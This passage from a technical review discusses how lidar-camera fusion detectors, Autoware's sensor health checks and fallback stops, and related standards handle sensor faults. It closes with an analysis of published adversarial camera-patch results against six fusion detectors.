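to the attention scores, where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the predicted box centres on the ground and training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The bias reduces the influence of boxes that belong to other objects. This step raised mAP from 55.0 to 55.9 with four lidar beams, from 64.3 to 64.6 with mud on the lenses, and from 71.3 to 71.5 on clean data. MEFormer does not use it when a sensor is missing. It also needs all three decoding paths, which slows the detector from CMT's 3.4 frames a second to 3.1, or by about 28 milliseconds a frame.

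MoME takes 274 milliseconds a frame, only 4 more than CMT, because each query passes through just one decoder. That is under four frames a second, far slower than a lidar scans. Park and colleagues also tried running all three decoders and keeping the box with the highest confidence. This took 310 milliseconds and scored 33.4 mAP on clean data. They attribute the low score to confidence values that are not comparable between decoders. This version had the best relative robustness in the experiment, 1.13, because the ratio's denominator is the clean score, which was very low.

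### SARFusion: adding an estimate for the whole scene

Fog and darkness affect a whole scene, and a window 3 m wide may not contain enough evidence to recognise them. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) therefore combines local evidence like MoME's with an estimate of conditions across the scene. A small transformer condenses all the lidar and image features into one vector. Training pulls this vector towards the text embedding of a short description of the scene, covering conditions such as weather and time of day. The network needs no description on the road, because it computes the vector from the sensor data alone.

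For each query, the router then takes the scene vector and the evidence from the windows, and outputs probabilities for the same three choices. All queries in a frame share the same scene vector, so it can shift the balance between the sensors but cannot show where a fault is.

SARFusion scores 71.1 mAP on clean nuScenes validation data, nearly the same as MoME. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on the simulated weather conditions among Dong and colleagues' 27 corruptions, without training it for those conditions.

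| mAP | Clean | Snow | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, as listed by Park and colleagues | 70.3 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| CMT, as listed by Zhao and colleagues | 70.3 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.5 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| SARFusion | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

SARFusion has the best scores in all three conditions, but its lead is uncertain. The two papers list different results for CMT on what should be the same test, and some of the numbers appear to be in the wrong column. Zhao and colleagues report a lead of 7.8 points in fog over the strongest competitor, but their comparison leaves out MoME. SARFusion leads MoME's published scores by 1.3 points in fog and 3.1 points in sunlight.

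Zhao and colleagues also did not measure how much the scene estimate alone contributes in bad weather. They tested its effect only on clean data, where it raised mAP from 70.8 to 71.1. When they left the text descriptions out of training, mAP fell to 69.6, which is worse than using no scene estimate. The effect could be larger in fog, where the estimate is meant to help.

Zhao and colleagues show only a chart of which decoders the queries go to when a sensor is lost. Most go to the camera decoder when the lidar fails and to the lidar decoder when the cameras fail. They report no detection scores for these faults and no computing time.

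### ReliFusion: one score for each sensor

ReliFusion, which Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, present, estimates reliability more coarsely. It works on top-down maps and gives each sensor one score between 0 and 1. In training, the network learns to place the lidar and camera features of an unaltered frame close together in a shared space and to push corrupted data away. A small layer then converts each sensor's position in that space, $z$, into its score:

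$$C_L=\sigma(W_L z_L+b_L),\qquad C_C=\sigma(W_C z_C+b_C)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The scores scale the two halves of the fused map:

$$F=C_L\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_C K_L^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_L+C_C\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_L K_C^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_C$$

The values $V$ hold the features, and the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ determine how much each feature counts. If the lidar fails and $C_L$ drops to 0, the first half disappears as intended. But in the second half, the weights on the camera features still depend on $Q_L$, which comes from the damaged lidar map, so the lidar would keep some influence even with a perfect reliability score. Unlike in UniBEV, the two scores do not have to add up to 1, so the fused signal can shrink when one of them falls.

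Sadeghian and colleagues added ReliFusion's parts one at a time and measured mAP under the lidar faults of nuScenes-R.

| | Lidar within 90° either side | Lidar within 60° either side | No lidar | Points deleted from half of the objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic detector | 33.3 | 25.4 | 5.1 | 38.6 |
| With attention across cameras and past frames | 43.9 | 36.6 | 17.2 | 45.4 |
| With mutual attention between the sensors | 49.4 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 50.3 |
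| With reliability scores | 52.4 | 44.9 | 24.6 | 53.1 |

The reliability scores add between 2.8 and 4.6 points. Attention across the cameras and past frames adds more in every column and accounts for 12 of the 19.5 points gained without lidar. On clean data, ReliFusion scores 70.6.

When lidar covers only a 120° sector, ReliFusion reaches 44.9, about six points below MoME, as one would expect when a single score has to cover both the intact and the missing part of a scan. Without any lidar, it reaches 24.6, compared with 42.5 for MoME and 34.9 for the camera-only DETR3D. The paper lists two different NDS values for this result, 28.7 and 39.7, so it deserves some caution. Sadeghian and colleagues report no computing time.

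### ModalPatch: filling the gap from past frames

All of these detectors need at least one working sensor. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, describe an add-on that also covers moments when both streams drop out. It leaves the original detector's weights unchanged and stores the features of the last six frames for each sensor. When a sensor's data are missing, a transformer estimates how the features have changed and adds this change to the latest stored ones:

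$$\hat F_t=F_{t-1}+D(F_{t-1},\dots,F_{t-6})$$

During training, Li and colleagues compare $\hat F_t$ with the real features, which are available because nothing is missing from the recordings. A second network estimates the variance $\sigma^2$ of each predicted feature from the prediction itself. Its loss grows with

$$\frac{\lVert\hat F-F\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2$$

so it pays for a small variance where the prediction is wrong and for a large variance where the prediction is right. The module then exchanges information between the two sensors' features and gives less weight to the uncertain ones.

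Li and colleagues tested four detectors on nuScenes, randomly dropping each sensor's data in 10%, 30% or 50% of frames. The sensors dropped out independently, so at 50% both were missing in about a quarter of frames. The table gives mAP without and with ModalPatch.

| | No data missing | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.7 | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
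| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 → 68.7 | 45.4 → 59.0 | 27.9 → 44.1 |
| Average gain | – | 4.70 | 11.14 | 11.93 |

The module passes available features on unaltered, so accuracy on clean data does not change. At the 50% drop rate, it added 8 to 37 milliseconds per frame, depending on the detector.

The average gains probably overstate the benefit, because Li and colleagues replaced missing data with zeros for every detector except UniBEV. CMT then scored 0.3 mAP on cameras alone, although Yan and colleagues had measured 38.3 after training it with missing sensors. The two groups seem to have tested the same weights, since their scores with both sensors and with lidar alone nearly agree. CMT probably scored so low because it received the zeros as lidar data, when it should have received no lidar tokens.

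Weighting CMT's published scores by how often each sensor combination occurs gives an estimate of its score with correct handling of missing sensors. At the 30% drop rate, the estimate is about 55, compared with 42.9 when missing inputs are replaced with zeros and 58.8 with ModalPatch. This estimate is slightly high, since the same method gives 51 for UniBEV, which scored 48.9. UniBEV already handles missing sensors, so its gains of 3.0, 7.7 and 10.8 points are a better measure of ModalPatch's benefit.

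### How long a prediction can last

ModalPatch's test consists mostly of short gaps. If frames drop out independently with probability $p$, a gap lasts $1/(1-p)$ frames on average, which is 1.1 frames at the 10% rate, 1.4 at 30% and 2 at 50%. Even at 50%, only one gap in eight lasts longer than three frames. The labelled frames of nuScenes are half a second apart, so if Li and colleagues used those, the average gap was between 0.6 and 1 second. They do not report scores by gap length.

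Longer gaps would probably be much harder. Suppose a network perfectly predicts the position of any object that keeps the same speed and direction, and a car ahead brakes at 3 m/s². The prediction is 0.4 m off after half a second, 1.5 m after one second and 6 m after two. nuScenes allows errors of up to 4 m, so the car counts as missed after about 1.6 seconds. An object that appears during the gap, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, is not in the stored features.

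A real network does worse than perfect extrapolation. Li and colleagues describe no correction for the vehicle's own motion, so the transformer has to learn that shift too. They train it to predict one frame ahead from real features, but in a longer gap it has to work from its own earlier predictions, and the errors accumulate. The variance network's training has the same limitation, so it may underestimate the uncertainty of later predictions.

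In one of their experiments, they ran UniBEV on lidar alone with half of the frames missing, so only the stored frames could help fill the gaps. Prediction raised its score from 23.9 to 36.6, compared with 58.2 when no frames were missing. This recovered a little over a third of the loss, even though most of the gaps were short.

ModalPatch could bridge a dropped frame or two, which would help when a cable is overloaded, but not when a stream stays stuck for over a minute, the rare case that Yu and colleagues describe. The vehicle's planning software would also receive boxes based on predictions in the same form as any others, because ModalPatch uses the variance only to adjust attention weights inside the network.

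### Reliability estimates on unfamiliar faults

MoME, SARFusion and ReliFusion all assess a sensor from its features, which a fault may have damaged. This can work well if the fault resembles one from training, as with the lost lidar sector. Otherwise the network may treat bad data as good.

Park and colleagues trained MoME's router only on the complete loss of a sensor, then tested it with the lidar reduced to a single beam. MoME scored 30.5, 12 points lower than with no lidar. Sending every query to the camera decoder would have scored about 42.5, so the router must have sent many queries to the wrong decoder. Perhaps the few remaining points made the windows look more like a normal scan than an empty one.

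False points seem to disrupt the router even more. In the single crosstalk test by Thai and colleagues, MoME did far worse than it does with no lidar at all.

The weather results look better, but they are a weak test of the router because one that always chose fusion would have done just as well. In simulated fog, MoME sent 99% of its queries to the fused decoder, compared with 94% on clean data. That was probably the right choice, since MoME scored 67.9 in fog and cannot exceed about 63.6 with lidar alone even in clear weather. The same applies to rain, where MoME also sent 99% of its queries to the fused decoder and scored 72.2.

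Some faults don't make a single frame look abnormal. A frozen lidar scan looks normal in every window, so the router would keep sending queries to the fused decoder. A camera that has turned by 1° also produces normal images. The turn moves the router's image window by only about 22 of its 240 pixels, so the router would probably still choose the fused decoder, which would then combine lidar and image features that no longer match. Park and colleagues did not test either fault, or whether someone could deliberately mislead the router.

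ReliFusion's shared feature space might in principle expose such a mismatch, because the lidar and camera features would no longer agree. But disagreement alone does not identify the faulty sensor, and each sensor's score depends only on that sensor's features. Sadeghian and colleagues tested ReliFusion only on missing data and hidden objects, and do not specify which corruptions they used to train the scores. Zhao and colleagues say only that they trained SARFusion's router with "modality degradation or dropout".

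Training on more kinds of faults would probably help, and Park and colleagues list it as future work, but it would not cover faults that nobody thought to simulate. A check outside the network can catch some of these without training. For example, counting the returned points would have immediately revealed the single-beam lidar, but not crosstalk, which adds points.

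## Autoware: sensor health checks and fallback driving

Counting a lidar's points is a job for the software around the detector. Vehicle makers usually keep that software private, but the code and documentation are public for Autoware, the driving stack in which Shahriar and colleagues simulated their collisions. In its default configuration, Autoware 2.0.0 can report within a few tenths of a second that a lidar has stopped sending data, but it runs no check that would detect mud on a lidar's window.

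These defaults are a starting point, since Autoware's developers aim to provide a platform that users adapt to their own vehicles (*Perception component design*). Some thresholds below come from 2024 and 2025 documentation, and a vehicle builder may have changed them.

### Which detectors run

As in the DejaVu simulations, Autoware's default setup detects objects with lidar and uses cameras only for traffic lights. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* pairs a neural network, normally CenterPoint, with a simpler method that clusters neighbouring points. Both send their results to a tracker, which follows each object over time.

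Autoware includes a camera-only detection network, BEVDet, but doesn't run it as a backup. According to Autoware's *Perception launch files*, developers choose a detection pipeline in a configuration file before the software starts, and the documentation describes no automatic switch between pipelines. Autoware normally detects objects with lidar alone, so a camera failure requires no switch.

A builder can select a version of BEVFusion-MIT instead. Autoware Foundation's *BEVFusion for Autoware* offers a lidar-only model and a model for lidar and six cameras, and lists full integration of the fusion mode as future work. The fusion model waits until every camera has delivered one image. It then uses the latest image from each camera, however old, so if a camera fails, the model keeps using its last image. The developers advise against fusion where camera data often drop out.

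Running a camera-only detector alongside the lidar detectors comes closer to a real backup. The tracker accepts up to 12 inputs and doesn't wait for all of them, so it can continue with boxes from the cameras if the lidar detectors stop. This is late fusion, but unlike in CLOCs, the camera detector produces its own 3D boxes.

This setup still has weaknesses. BEVDet passes on any object with a confidence of at least 0.2, compared with 0.35 for CenterPoint, and the tracker may start a new track from it. The developers planned a stricter threshold for camera-only detections to limit false alarms, but version 2.0.0 doesn't apply one. Autoware also uses lidar to find obstacles that belong to no known class, map blind spots and locate the vehicle by matching scans to a stored map, and camera boxes don't replace lidar for any of these tasks.

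### From a silent lidar to a stop

The sample vehicle in Autoware's *Sensing launch files* has four lidars, at the top, left, right and rear. Suppose the top one stops sending data just after a scan.

Each lidar has its own chain of small programs, called nodes, that decode the data, delete points on the vehicle's own body, correct for motion and remove noise. Another node then merges the four point clouds into one, as Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design* explains. This merging node, Autoware's *concatenate_and_time_synchronize_node*, is the first to detect the fault. It starts a timer, set to 0.1 s by default, when the first cloud of a new set arrives. If the top lidar's cloud hasn't arrived by the time limit, the node merges the other three, publishes the result and sends an ERROR-level diagnostic message naming the missing lidar.

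The detector therefore receives a partial scan and keeps running. The merging node doesn't wait for the fault to clear, and this step doesn't stop the vehicle.

Autoware then collects the diagnostic messages in a graph. The lowest entries represent individual sensors, the entries above them represent functions that need those sensors, and the top entries represent driving modes. An error passes upwards to whatever depends on the faulty part. In the example from Autoware's *Diagnostics*, perception needs the camera and the lidar, localisation needs the lidar and the inertial sensor, and autonomous driving needs perception, localisation and the vehicle interface. A lidar error would therefore disable perception, localisation and autonomous driving. The emergency mode would stay available because it needs only the vehicle interface.

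This example doesn't treat one sensor as a substitute for another, so a camera error alone also ends autonomous driving. The builder sets these dependencies in the graph's configuration file. The missing top lidar stops the vehicle only if that file links the merging node's error to the driving mode.

The graph can also hold an error after the fault has gone. With a one-second holding time, a half-second error clears by itself, but an error that lasts longer than a second remains until someone resets it. This keeps a loose cable from repeatedly switching autonomous driving on and off.

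The graph software publishes which driving modes are available, as Autoware's *System diagnostic graph* explains, and a program called the MRM handler chooses the response. MRM stands for minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that brings a vehicle to a safe stop after a fault. Autoware's *Fail-safe* lists three:

- a comfortable stop, with gentle braking;
- an emergency stop, with as much braking as possible;
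- pulling over to the side of the road.

Autoware's standard launch configuration enables the comfortable stop and the emergency stop but not pulling over. A comfortable stop can turn into an emergency stop, but not the other way round. The package defaults of Autoware's *mrm_handler* also switch off the comfortable stop, leaving only the emergency stop. The handler turns on the hazard lights, and its braking commands reach the vehicle through a gate that normally passes on the planner's commands, as Autoware's *Node diagram* shows.

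The handler also starts an emergency stop if it receives no list of available modes for 0.5 s, in case the monitoring itself has failed.

So in a degraded mode, the default Autoware stops the vehicle. None of the listed responses lets it continue at a lower speed, and the default software doesn't provide the function that asks a person to take over. Pulling over after a lidar failure would be difficult anyway, because the vehicle has lost part of what it uses to find its position.

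### A blocked lidar

If mud covers part of the top lidar's window, the lidar still sends a cloud every 0.1 s with a correct timestamp, but with fewer points. The merging node records that all four clouds have arrived and reports no error. A lidar with a single working beam would also pass. The node publishes how much of the merged cloud came from each lidar, so a small extra program could count the points and raise an alarm if there were too few.

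Autoware has a blockage check, but its developers list it as a module that the default pipeline doesn't use. The check turns the raw points into a depth image and looks for regions with no returns. A related dust check looks for small gaps in the part of the image where the ground should appear. With its default settings, the blockage check raises an ERROR when more than 10% of the area is blocked. The settings also include a threshold of 50 consecutive blocked scans, or five seconds at 10 scans a second.

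If the share refers to the lidar's full circle, a full-height blockage could be up to 36° wide without raising an alarm. At 20 m, that gap is 13 m across, enough to hide a bus. A low threshold can cause false alarms, since open sky and dark, distant surfaces also return no points. TIER IV, the company that started Autoware, publishes a tool, *Evaluate LiDAR diagnostics*, that plays recorded drives through the blockage check and a second check for fog and rain, so builders can see when each raises an alarm.

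### How far the vehicle travels

A vehicle at speed $v$ that starts braking after a delay $t$ and then slows at a constant rate $a$ travels

$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a vehicle travels 6.9 m during a half-second delay. Braking at an assumed, fairly gentle 2.5 m/s² takes another 38.6 m, for a total of 45.5 m.

Half a second is a reasonable allowance for the MRM handler to respond when the top lidar goes silent. The next set of scans begins about 0.1 s after the last good one, the merging node waits another 0.1 s, and the handler, which runs 10 times a second, can add up to 0.1 s more. The total is roughly 0.3 s, plus the time the graph takes to pass on the error.

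The delay is longer if every lidar stops sending data, for example because a shared power supply fails. The merging node then has no cloud to start its timer. Autoware's *topic_state_monitor* covers this case by checking that messages keep arriving. In 2024, its default was to report an error after 1.0 s without a message. The table compares these delays at 50 km/h.

| Fault | Delay | Distance before braking | Total, braking at 2.5 m/s² | Total, braking at 4 m/s² |
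|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lidar silent | 0.5 s (assumed) | 6.9 m | 45.5 m | 31.1 m |
| All lidars silent | 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 52.5 m | 38.0 m |
| Lidar blocked for 50 scans | 5.0 s | 69.4 m | 108.0 m | 93.6 m |

In the last row, the delay matters more than the braking. By default, CenterPoint covers 76.8 m ahead of the vehicle. After five seconds, the vehicle has driven through almost all the road it scanned before the blockage, so it starts braking without having seen what lies ahead in the blocked direction.

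The gentler stop is safe only if the road was clear for the whole stopping distance when the fault occurred. If there is an undetected stationary car 40 m ahead, a vehicle that starts braking after half a second hits it at about 19 km/h when braking at 2.5 m/s², but stops 9 m short when braking at 4 m/s². However, harder braking raises the risk of being hit from behind.

The comfortable stop also takes 5.6 s, and the vehicle has to avoid other road users during that time. Autoware's tracker helps a little, because it publishes predicted positions 10 times a second even when a detector has stopped. But, as with ModalPatch, the predictions fail when a car brakes or a new pedestrian appears. Because the tracker keeps publishing, a monitor that checks only whether its messages arrive on time may not detect that the positions in them are based on old detections.

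### What each kind of check misses

Health checks fall into three groups. Signal checks examine one sensor's data stream, cross-sensor checks compare one sensor's data with another's, and output checks examine the bounding boxes the network produces.

| Check | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: do messages arrive, with plausible timestamps? | silent sensor, lost or late scans | mud, crosstalk, miscalibration, old data with new timestamps |
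| Signal: is the window blocked? | mud, leaves | crosstalk, a turned lidar, dirt that only shortens the range |
| Comparison: do lidar and camera data match? | a turned camera, frames from different moments | faults that affect both sensors in the same way |
| Output: does each box contain lidar points? | boxes with nothing behind them | objects the network failed to detect |

Signal checks take little compute and give clear results, but they depend on limits that suit each sensor. With the 2024 defaults, the message monitor warns only when the rate drops below one message every two seconds. A lidar that delivers two scans a second instead of ten would pass, although a vehicle at 50 km/h would drive 7 m between scans.

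The merging node accepts a lidar's point cloud if its timestamp falls within a set window of the expected time (10 ms by default), so this check would not detect a DejaVu attack.

Comparisons can catch some of these faults, as in Shahriar's AION and the edge-matching test for calibration drift. Autoware's default object detection offers little to compare, because its neural network and clustering method use the same lidar points. Both would miss a car hidden by a blocked lidar window.

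Output checks are the weakest of the three for sensor faults. Autoware's object validator, which is off by default, removes boxes that contain no obstacle points. It can remove a phantom car, but not one created by false points from crosstalk, because that box does contain points. It also can't add a missing car. A failed detector produces an empty list of objects, which is also the correct output on an empty road.

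As with calibration drift, a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), treat this as a mathematical problem, drawing on older theory about computer processors that test one another. In that theory, a system of $n$ units can identify every set of up to $\kappa$ faulty units only if

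$$n\ge 2\kappa+1$$

and at least $\kappa$ other units test each unit. With one camera detector and one lidar detector, $n$ is 2, so $\kappa$ is 0. To identify one faulty detector, the vehicle needs a third, for instance one that uses radar. Antonante and colleagues also include comparisons over time. A car that was present a tenth of a second ago shouldn't vanish, and such comparisons can supply evidence that a single moment lacks.

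Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone built working fault monitors in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022). Their diagnostic graph links the parts of a perception system to tests that compare their outputs, and an algorithm infers from the failed tests which parts are faulty. They tried fixed rules, probabilistic inference and learned models, testing each on realistic failures recreated in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack. The monitors did better than simpler baselines, added very little computation and raised alarms that could have prevented some of the accidents. The simulator results don't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms over months of real driving.

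Autoware's graph treats each error report as correct and works out which driving modes depend on the faulty part. This is easier than weighing conflicting evidence, but a fault that no single node reports never enters the graph. A learned reliability estimate like MoME's doesn't fill this gap, because the router's choice is used only inside the detector and doesn't slow the vehicle.

### What the standards and rules require

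SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the stopped state at the end of a fallback the minimal risk condition. A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over, but a Level 4 or 5 system has to reach that condition itself (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). The Center criticises the term as ambiguous because it doesn't settle whether stopping in a traffic lane is good enough. It also describes an earlier proposal to rank stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park.

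According to *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, the right condition depends on where the vehicle operates and on the fault. On a motorway, a vehicle with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop at once. Of these two responses, Autoware's default configuration can do only the immediate stop. According to the scope given in BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, an international standard sets minimum requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres, starting with in-lane stops.

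Two ISO standards divide sensor problems by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts, such as a lidar with a broken cable. Developers who follow it rate each hazard, and for serious ones they need mechanisms that detect the fault and bring the vehicle to a safe state in time. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although every part works as designed, such as when heavy rain or fog limits what a lidar can measure. Mud on a healthy lidar seems closer to the fog case, and a team that tests only for broken parts could easily overlook it. Neither standard sets a minimum score for a detector that has lost a sensor.

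UN Regulation 157 sets numerical requirements for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 s after the request. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. The manoeuvre should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². For a top speed of 60 km/h, the sensors must reach at least 46 m ahead. Stopping from that speed takes about 43 m with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². Manufacturers also need a strategy for conditions that shorten the detection range, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver.

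WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026 that would also cover driverless vehicles. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about half a year after adoption, so Regulation 157 is still in force for automated driving in October 2026. The broader regulation relies mainly on the manufacturer's own safety case and on audits of its safety management, so it will matter a good deal whether auditors ask for detection scores under sensor faults.

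### A robotaxi operator and a recall

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, describes a vehicle with much more redundancy than Autoware's sample. Its sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping fields of view. These three kinds of sensor meet the three-unit minimum for identifying a faulty one. Waymo's 2021 safety report describes backup braking, steering and power, and a second computer that runs in the background and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. The vehicle's response depends on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure, and it can pull over as well as stop. The company's own account gives no figures for how often sensors fail, how long the software takes to identify a failure, or how accurate detection remains with one type of sensor missing.

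In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's camera-based driver assistance after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency asked, among other things, whether the system can detect when its view is poor and respond appropriately. Because a human driver must supervise this system, the case is more relevant to sensor health checks, the first step in Autoware's chain, than to the fallback driving at its end.

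In May 2025, Ford recalled about 1.1 million vehicles in the United States because a software error could make the reversing camera's picture freeze, arrive late or not appear at all. A driver will notice a missing picture, but may take a frozen one for a live view and miss a child who has just walked behind the car. Autoware's fusion model has the same weakness when it reuses the last image from a dead camera. Software can easily detect a frozen stream by comparing successive images, because sensor noise means that two images from a working camera are practically never identical. This check doesn't catch a late stream, whose images still change normally, so detecting the delay takes a trustworthy clock or a second sensor.

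## One camera patch against six fusion detectors

Comparing successive images would expose a frozen camera, but not an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to mislead a neural network. The camera works normally and its images arrive on time, but a patch lying on the road may make the detector stop reporting people standing near it. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a pattern that affects only the camera images can defeat detectors that also use lidar.

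Cheng and colleagues attacked the camera, although lidar supplies most of the accuracy in these detectors and a second sensor is often regarded as a defence because it can contradict the first. They confirmed lidar's larger role by scrambling random pixels or random lidar points, and the detectors lost far more accuracy from the damaged lidar data. They chose the camera because printing a pattern is cheap, whereas earlier attacks on lidar data needed laser equipment or 3D-printed objects.

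### Two patches and 375 frames

The six fusion detectors are TransFusion, BEVFusion-MIT, BEVFusion-PKU, PointAugmenting, DeepInteraction and UVTR, a 2022 design that puts both sensors' features into a common 3D grid. Cheng and colleagues added the camera-only BEVFormer for comparison.

The road patch was prepared on the first 245 frames of a 490-frame nuScenes recording and tested on the other 245. In this recording, the car waits at a traffic light. The pattern was inserted digitally into the front camera's images as if it lay on the road 7 m ahead. The object patch was tested on 130 frames of a second recording, in which the car follows another vehicle. Its pattern was placed on that vehicle's rear and covered about a ninth of it. The two tests used 375 frames in all, and the lidar data stayed the same throughout.

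The table gives mAP over seven object classes for the road patch and the followed vehicle's mean detection score (confidence) for the object patch.

| | mAP without road patch | With road patch | Change | Target's score without object patch | With object patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 82.4 | 35.3 | −57.2% | 0.712 | 0.168 | −76.4% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 88.6 | 55.3 | −37.6% | 0.714 | 0.219 | −69.4% |
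| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | +0.1% | 0.655 | 0.070 | −89.2% |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | +0.1% | 0.658 | 0.110 | −83.3% |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | +1.4% | 0.894 | 0.189 | −78.8% |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | −1.1% | 0.734 | 0.177 | −75.9% |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 51.9 | 51.4 | −1.1% | 0.955 | 0.095 | −90.0% |

The road patch severely reduced the accuracy of both BEVFusion detectors but barely affected the other four. Pedestrians were among the worst-affected classes, with average precision falling from 99.0 to 24.2 for BEVFusion-PKU and from 98.9 to 33.7 for BEVFusion-MIT.

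The object patch worked on every detector. With the patch, the target's average score was below 0.3, the minimum Cheng and colleagues require for a valid detection. The mAP for the other objects in the scene changed by at most 0.34% for the fusion detectors. A vehicle under this attack would therefore miss the vehicle directly in front of it but still detect the surrounding traffic about as well as before, so the rest of its output would not reveal the problem.

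These percentages come from one street and one followed vehicle. The test frames directly follow the frames used to prepare the patch, so they show the same place moments later. The attacker knows everything about the detector, and each detector faced a patch made specifically for it. The results therefore show how badly each detector can fail, but not how often it would fail if someone left the same patch at a different junction.

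### Sensitive everywhere or only on objects

Before the patch tests, Cheng and colleagues mapped how strongly changes in each part of an image could lower a detector's scores, and averaged the maps over ten scenes. They called a detector object-sensitive if the areas showing objects were on average more than three times as sensitive as the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

The two BEVFusion detectors are globally sensitive, while the other four fusion detectors and BEVFormer are object-sensitive. The road patch results match this division exactly. A smaller check on single images also matches it. A patch on the road lowered BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy on pedestrians but not DeepInteraction's. A patch on two pedestrians hid them from both detectors, but it also affected BEVFusion-PKU's detection of people nearby.

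Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the network that extracts the image features. Both BEVFusion detectors use a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers can carry information from one part of an image to another. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use ResNet, whose small filters combine mostly neighbouring pixels. To test this explanation, they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, and its sensitivity became more concentrated on objects.

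That is good evidence that the image network matters, since the fusion method stayed the same. But the paper reports only the retrained detector's sensitivity map, not its mAP with a patch on the road, so it is unclear how much of the 37.6% loss would disappear.

The fusion method may also contribute. The BEVFusion detectors spread image features over the top-down map, mix neighbouring squares, and choose their object candidates from the result. Altered features from the road can therefore reach squares that contain a pedestrian. TransFusion takes its candidates from lidar and uses a mask to restrict each one to the image area around its box, so a pattern elsewhere on the road mostly falls outside the masks.

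Cheng and colleagues recommend ResNet for security, but it would probably help only against road patches, not against patches on objects. The target's score fell by an average of 82% in the four object-sensitive fusion detectors and 73% in the two BEVFusion detectors.

### The same detectors with missing or dirty cameras

The next table compares these losses with the effects of two benign camera faults. The first column comes from MultiCorrupt, in which Beemelmanns and colleagues dropped random camera frames, and the second from the nuScenes-R test with mud spots on the images. Both columns show the share of the clean score that remained. A dash means the benchmark did not include the detector.

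| | Camera frames missing, NDS kept | Dirty lenses, mAP kept | Road patch, mAP lost | Object patch, target's score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 98.5% | 98% | none | 89.2% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 97.4% | – | 37.6% | 69.4% |
| DeepInteraction | 84.2% | – | none | 83.3% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | – | 96% | 57.2% | 76.4% |
| PointAugmenting | – | 87% | 1.1% | 75.9% |

TransFusion did best with missing frames but lost the most under the object patch. BEVFusion-MIT did almost as well with missing frames, but the road patch cut its mAP by more than a third. DeepInteraction had by far the worst score with missing frames but was unaffected by the road patch. Similarly, mud on the lenses barely affected BEVFusion-PKU, but the road patch cut its mAP by more than half. PointAugmenting did worse with mud but lost about 1% of its mAP to the road patch.

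Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Beemelmanns and colleagues made this comparison, and it has several weaknesses. MultiCorrupt shares only three detectors with the patch tests, so their ranking could easily be due to chance. NDS and mAP cover all objects in a scene, but the object patch result is the confidence for a single vehicle, so an 89% loss there isn't comparable with a 38% loss of mAP. MultiCorrupt uses the nuScenes validation set, while the patch tests use 375 frames from two recordings.

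The missing-camera test is also mild, since most of the images remain on average, while the patch appears in every frame. Blacking out every camera image would be a fairer comparison, but when Xie and colleagues did this, TransFusion still kept 94% of its NDS and BEVFusion-MIT kept 95%.

TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT show that a high score with missing cameras doesn't guarantee resistance to a patch. The table can't show how closely the two properties are related in general.

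### Lost information and false information

When camera data go missing, the detector has less evidence. When a patch is in view, it has evidence that points the wrong way. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simplified network in which each fused feature is a weighted sum of image and lidar features. If a patch changes an image feature by $\Delta$ and that feature has weight $w$, the fused feature becomes

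$$F' = F + w\,\Delta$$

The size of the change depends on $w$, which is small if the detector relies little on its cameras, and on $\Delta$. A missing camera sets the image feature to zero, so $\Delta$ is no larger than the feature itself, but a patch can push the feature well beyond the values that ordinary images produce.

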